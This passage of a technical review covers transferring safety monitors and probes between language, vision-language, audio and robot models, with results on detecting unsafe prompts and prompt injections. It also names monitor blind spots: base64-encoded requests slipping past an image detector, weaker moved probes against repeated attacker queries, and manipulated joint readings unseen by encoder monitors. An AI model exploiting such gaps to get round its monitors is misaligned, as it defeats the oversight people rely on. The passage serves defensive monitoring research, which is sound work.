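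r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₙ))

Suppose an old model represents an input as (3, 4) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosines between the input and the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. A new model rotates everything by 90 degrees and doubles it, so the input becomes (−8, 6) and the anchors become (0, 2) and (−2, 0). The cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8, so a probe trained on lists of these cosines would work in both models. But adding a constant to every vector would change the cosines, so a shift like the modality gap could cause errors.

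Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of word vectors that other researchers had trained separately. The average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in the two sets was 0.01. It rose to 0.86 when they instead represented each word by its similarity to 300 anchor words.

Stitching experiments suggest which layers would be easiest to map. In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) joined pairs of language models with a linear stitch, and the combined models wrote only slightly worse text than the originals. Middle layers joined fairly well, later layers less well, and the layer that turns tokens into vectors was extremely hard to join to anything. If the same holds for visual tokens, a monitor in the middle of the language model would be easier to move than one on the connector's output.

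A map can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) joined two language models with different architectures but the same width, depth and tokenizer. One combination was as accurate as one of its parents on multiple-choice questions, but predictions became much worse on Wikipedia articles, which were outside the stitch's training data. Hostile inputs are often unusual too, and none of these three papers tested them.

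Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, did test hostile inputs, though only as text. They moved probes between six language models from four families. First they ran 600 ordinary, unlabeled sentences through both models and saved the last token's activation 60 percent of the way through each. They centered the activations and put them in matrices A for the old model and B for the new one, with a row for each sentence. Then they looked for the rotation R that minimizes

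‖AR − B‖²

If w holds the old probe's weights, the new weights are R′w. The moved probe costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

On XSTest, the moved probes had an AUROC of 0.97 and caught 81.1 percent of unsafe prompts when the threshold was set to flag 5 percent of safe ones. Probes trained on the new model had an AUROC of 0.98 and caught 86.0 percent at the same setting. These moved probes were "mean-shift" probes, whose weights are the average hostile activation minus the average benign one. Moved logistic probes caught only 50.7 percent, partly because they rely more on directions in which the old model's activations barely vary, and those directions match poorly between models.

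As with SALLIE, the threshold was a separate problem. When Alpman and Altun set it using harmless prompts from a different collection, the moved probes flagged 31 percent of the safe XSTest prompts. Probes trained on the new model flagged 27 percent, so the false alarms came more from the choice of harmless prompts than from moving the probes.

More flexible maps, including small neural networks, fit the 600 sentences more closely than the rotation did, but probes transferred with them worked less well. A flexible map can fit ordinary text by shrinking directions that hardly vary in it, and the probe may need those directions. A rotation can't shrink one direction more than another. A good fit on ordinary data was also a poor guide in the stitching experiments.

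The choice of sentences mattered more. For prompt injections from a new source, the AUROC of moved logistic probes rose from 0.835 to 0.944 when the 600 sentences included code, dialogue and other languages. But when an attacker could query the detector 20 times, the moved probes caught 50 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false positive rate, compared with 83 percent for probes trained on the new model.

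The method saves less labeling than you might expect from these scores. On XSTest, a moved probe did about as well as a new one trained on 4 or fewer labeled examples. On the hardest of the four main tasks, it did about as well as a new one trained on 57. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labeled texts are available. Nobody in these studies moved a monitor between vision-language models. A developer could try it by running ordinary images with requests through both systems. A map fitted on text alone might not correct for what images add to the activations.

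### After a fine-tune

Fine-tuning may change a model so little that the old probe still works without a map. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on different narrow sets of bad data, such as insecure code and risky financial advice. They trained linear probes on each copy to recognize its harmful answers, then applied them unchanged to the other five. All 30 pairings did better than chance, and the best results came from layers 32 to 48.

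A working monitor has to do more than beat chance, and these probes detected harmful answers rather than hostile inputs. Weckauff and colleagues also moved probes only between fine-tuned copies, whereas a developer usually needs to move one from the original model to a fine-tuned copy. The old probe is therefore worth testing on the copy before anyone relies on it.

### Connectors with few tokens, and other routes for the image

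Some connectors condense the image into a few vectors. BLIP-2's connector has 32 learned "queries", each of which can collect information from anywhere in the image. The encoder still outputs one vector per patch, so a monitor there works as before. A monitor on the connector's output has only 32 vectors to read, but a given vector may not correspond to a particular part of the image. The later InstructBLIP also feeds the user's request into the connector. A monitor on that connector could detect some hazards that arise from the image and request together, which a monitor on LLaVA's connector can't do because that connector receives only the image.

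Llama 3.2 Vision doesn't put visual tokens in the text sequence at all. In the 11-billion-parameter version, 8 of the 40 layers use cross-attention, in which each text position collects information from the image vectors:

update to a text position = sum of (weight of image vector j × value of image vector j)

A monitor can still read the encoder and connector outputs, but the language model has no visual positions. A monitor inside the language model has to read the text positions, which contain no information about the image before the first cross-attention layer. Meta left the original language model's weights unchanged when it added these layers, so a monitor trained on text-only requests to the matching Llama 3.1 model should still work when there is no image.

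Qwen3-VL keeps visual positions but adds image information to them in stages. Besides the usual visual tokens, it takes vectors from three earlier encoder layers, passes each set through its own connector, and adds the results at the first three language-model layers. A monitor on the main connector therefore reads only one of four inputs. It could instead read all four, or read the visual positions just after the third addition, when all the image information has arrived. The second option delays monitoring by only a few layers. But adding vectors can hide differences between them, since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same sum as two zero vectors, so the choice needs testing.

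### Models without an encoder

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no image or audio encoder, unlike the smaller E2B version in the SALLIE tests. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, one large matrix multiplication replaces an image encoder of 550 million parameters. The multiplication turns each patch of 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 color values into a visual token of 3,840 numbers. The model then adds the patch's position and rescales the result.

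An encoder-free model has no encoder output to monitor, and the projected token is a poor substitute. Each image token depends on a single patch, and a linear probe on it is close to a linear probe on raw pixels, which can't recognize a weapon or a word. Audio tokens are similarly limited. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* notes that only the 48 language-model layers relate one 40-millisecond slice to another.

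*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) found that the first 12 layers of this Gemma model act as a speech encoder, and that a much smaller network trained to imitate them kept most of their performance. The audio positions after layer 12 are therefore a reasonable first place to try an early monitor, though it could run only after a quarter of the model's layers. It would also lose the main advantage of an encoder monitor, because those 12 layers might not work the same way if the rest of the language model were replaced.

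Visual tokens from models without a vision encoder preserve fine detail. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who obtained a model's visual tokens could read a five-character code in the original image. They trained networks to rebuild the image from the tokens and then read the code. They recovered 42 of 48 codes exactly from Gemma 4 and 46 of 48 from Fuyu, neither of which has an encoder. They recovered none from Qwen3-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-1.5, which have encoders, although they could nearly always find where the code was.

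This suggests that an encoder-free model's tokens contain more of the raw evidence for drawn text, and perhaps for altered pixels, than an encoder's tokens do. To use that evidence, a monitor needs enough computation to do some of the text recognition itself. Encoders still preserve some text, since LLaVA-1.5 answers many questions about words in photographs using the same encoder tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also found that averaging neighboring Gemma 4 tokens made exact recovery impossible, while shortening each token without dropping any did not. Averaging horizontal neighbors did the most damage because writing runs horizontally. A connector that merges patches may do better than simple averaging because it learns what to keep, but the result is a reason to test such connectors on small print.

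### Audio

Most systems that accept speech have the same three reading places as LLaVA. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) lists the encoders in several of them. Qwen 2.5 Omni, for example, uses a modified version of Whisper-large-v3, a speech recognition model. A monitor trained on the original Whisper might not work on the modified version, so a developer reusing an encoder monitor should check that the encoders have the same weights as well as the same name.

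With speech, an encoder monitor has the further advantage that it could raise an alarm while the user is still talking. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) describes the encoder in the smaller Gemma 4 models, which produces 25 vectors per second and works in chunks of 480 milliseconds. No vector depends on sound after the end of its chunk, so a monitor could respond about half a second after a dangerous phrase. In a 30-second recording, a two-second phrase covers 50 of 750 vectors, so averaging over the whole recording would dilute the phrase's signal.

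The main evidence on detecting hostile speech comes from inside a language model. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, look for the layer where a recording and its transcript have the most similar activations:

U = (average cosine of matching pairs) − (average cosine of mismatched pairs)

U is the average similarity between the activations of matching pairs minus the average for mismatched pairs, so averages of 0.8 and 0.5 give a U of 0.3. The subtraction matters because a layer can give all inputs similar activations whatever they mean. U peaked at layer 21 of 32 for speech in LLaMA-Omni 8B, and at layer 22 of 28 for images and captions in Molmo-7B. Computing U requires no hostile examples, so a developer can easily recompute it after replacing a component.

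Verma and colleagues then averaged the chosen layer's activations over all tokens and trained a small neural network on them. For the audio version, they created training data by converting an existing set of harmful and harmless text prompts to speech with a synthesizer. The detector correctly classified 91.1 percent of AIAH, a collection of spoken attacks, and its accuracy on eight other test sets ranged from 82.0 to 98.9 percent. A developer who has no recordings of harmful prompts can therefore make useful training data from text.

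Those figures are weak evidence about false alarms because several of the test sets contain only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100 percent on them. The lowest score came from a set that also includes harmless text. The same synthesizer produced much of the training and test speech, so detection could be harder with real voices, background noise or sounds optimized to attack the model.

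The image results have the same weakness. The detector averaged 95.4 percent on six collections of harmful images and requests, but its harmless training examples all came from one general benchmark. It also caught only 0.4 percent of images with the harmful request written in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

### Robots

Models that control robots add an action decoder after the encoder and language model to produce motor commands, according to a survey by Li and colleagues. Developers usually freeze the encoder or train it only lightly, so an encoder monitor from an ordinary vision-language model may still work. They usually train the language model on robot demonstrations, so its monitors need retesting.

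The type of action decoder determines how much a monitor in the language model can establish about the next movement:

- Some systems write actions as tokens, one after another, in the way a chat model writes words. A monitor can read the last token before each one.
- In others, a small network turns the language model's output into a movement in one step. A monitor can read that output just before the decoder does.
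- A third type, flow matching, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a movement. The same language-model activations can then lead to different movements, so only a monitor on the decoder's output can check the one the robot is about to make.

A detector that looks for signs of refusal, like HiddenDetect, finds little in a model trained to output movements instead of replies. Many robots also use readings of their own joint positions. Attackers can manipulate these readings, and a monitor at the image encoder can't detect the manipulation because the readings don't pass through it.

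Some systems plan a series of movements from a single camera image. If a robot makes 50 movements per second and plans 50 at a time, a monitor on the encoder or language model gets new activations only once a second. If a person steps in front of the robot just after an image is taken, the monitor can't detect them until the next image, so the robot also needs a faster check on the movements themselves.
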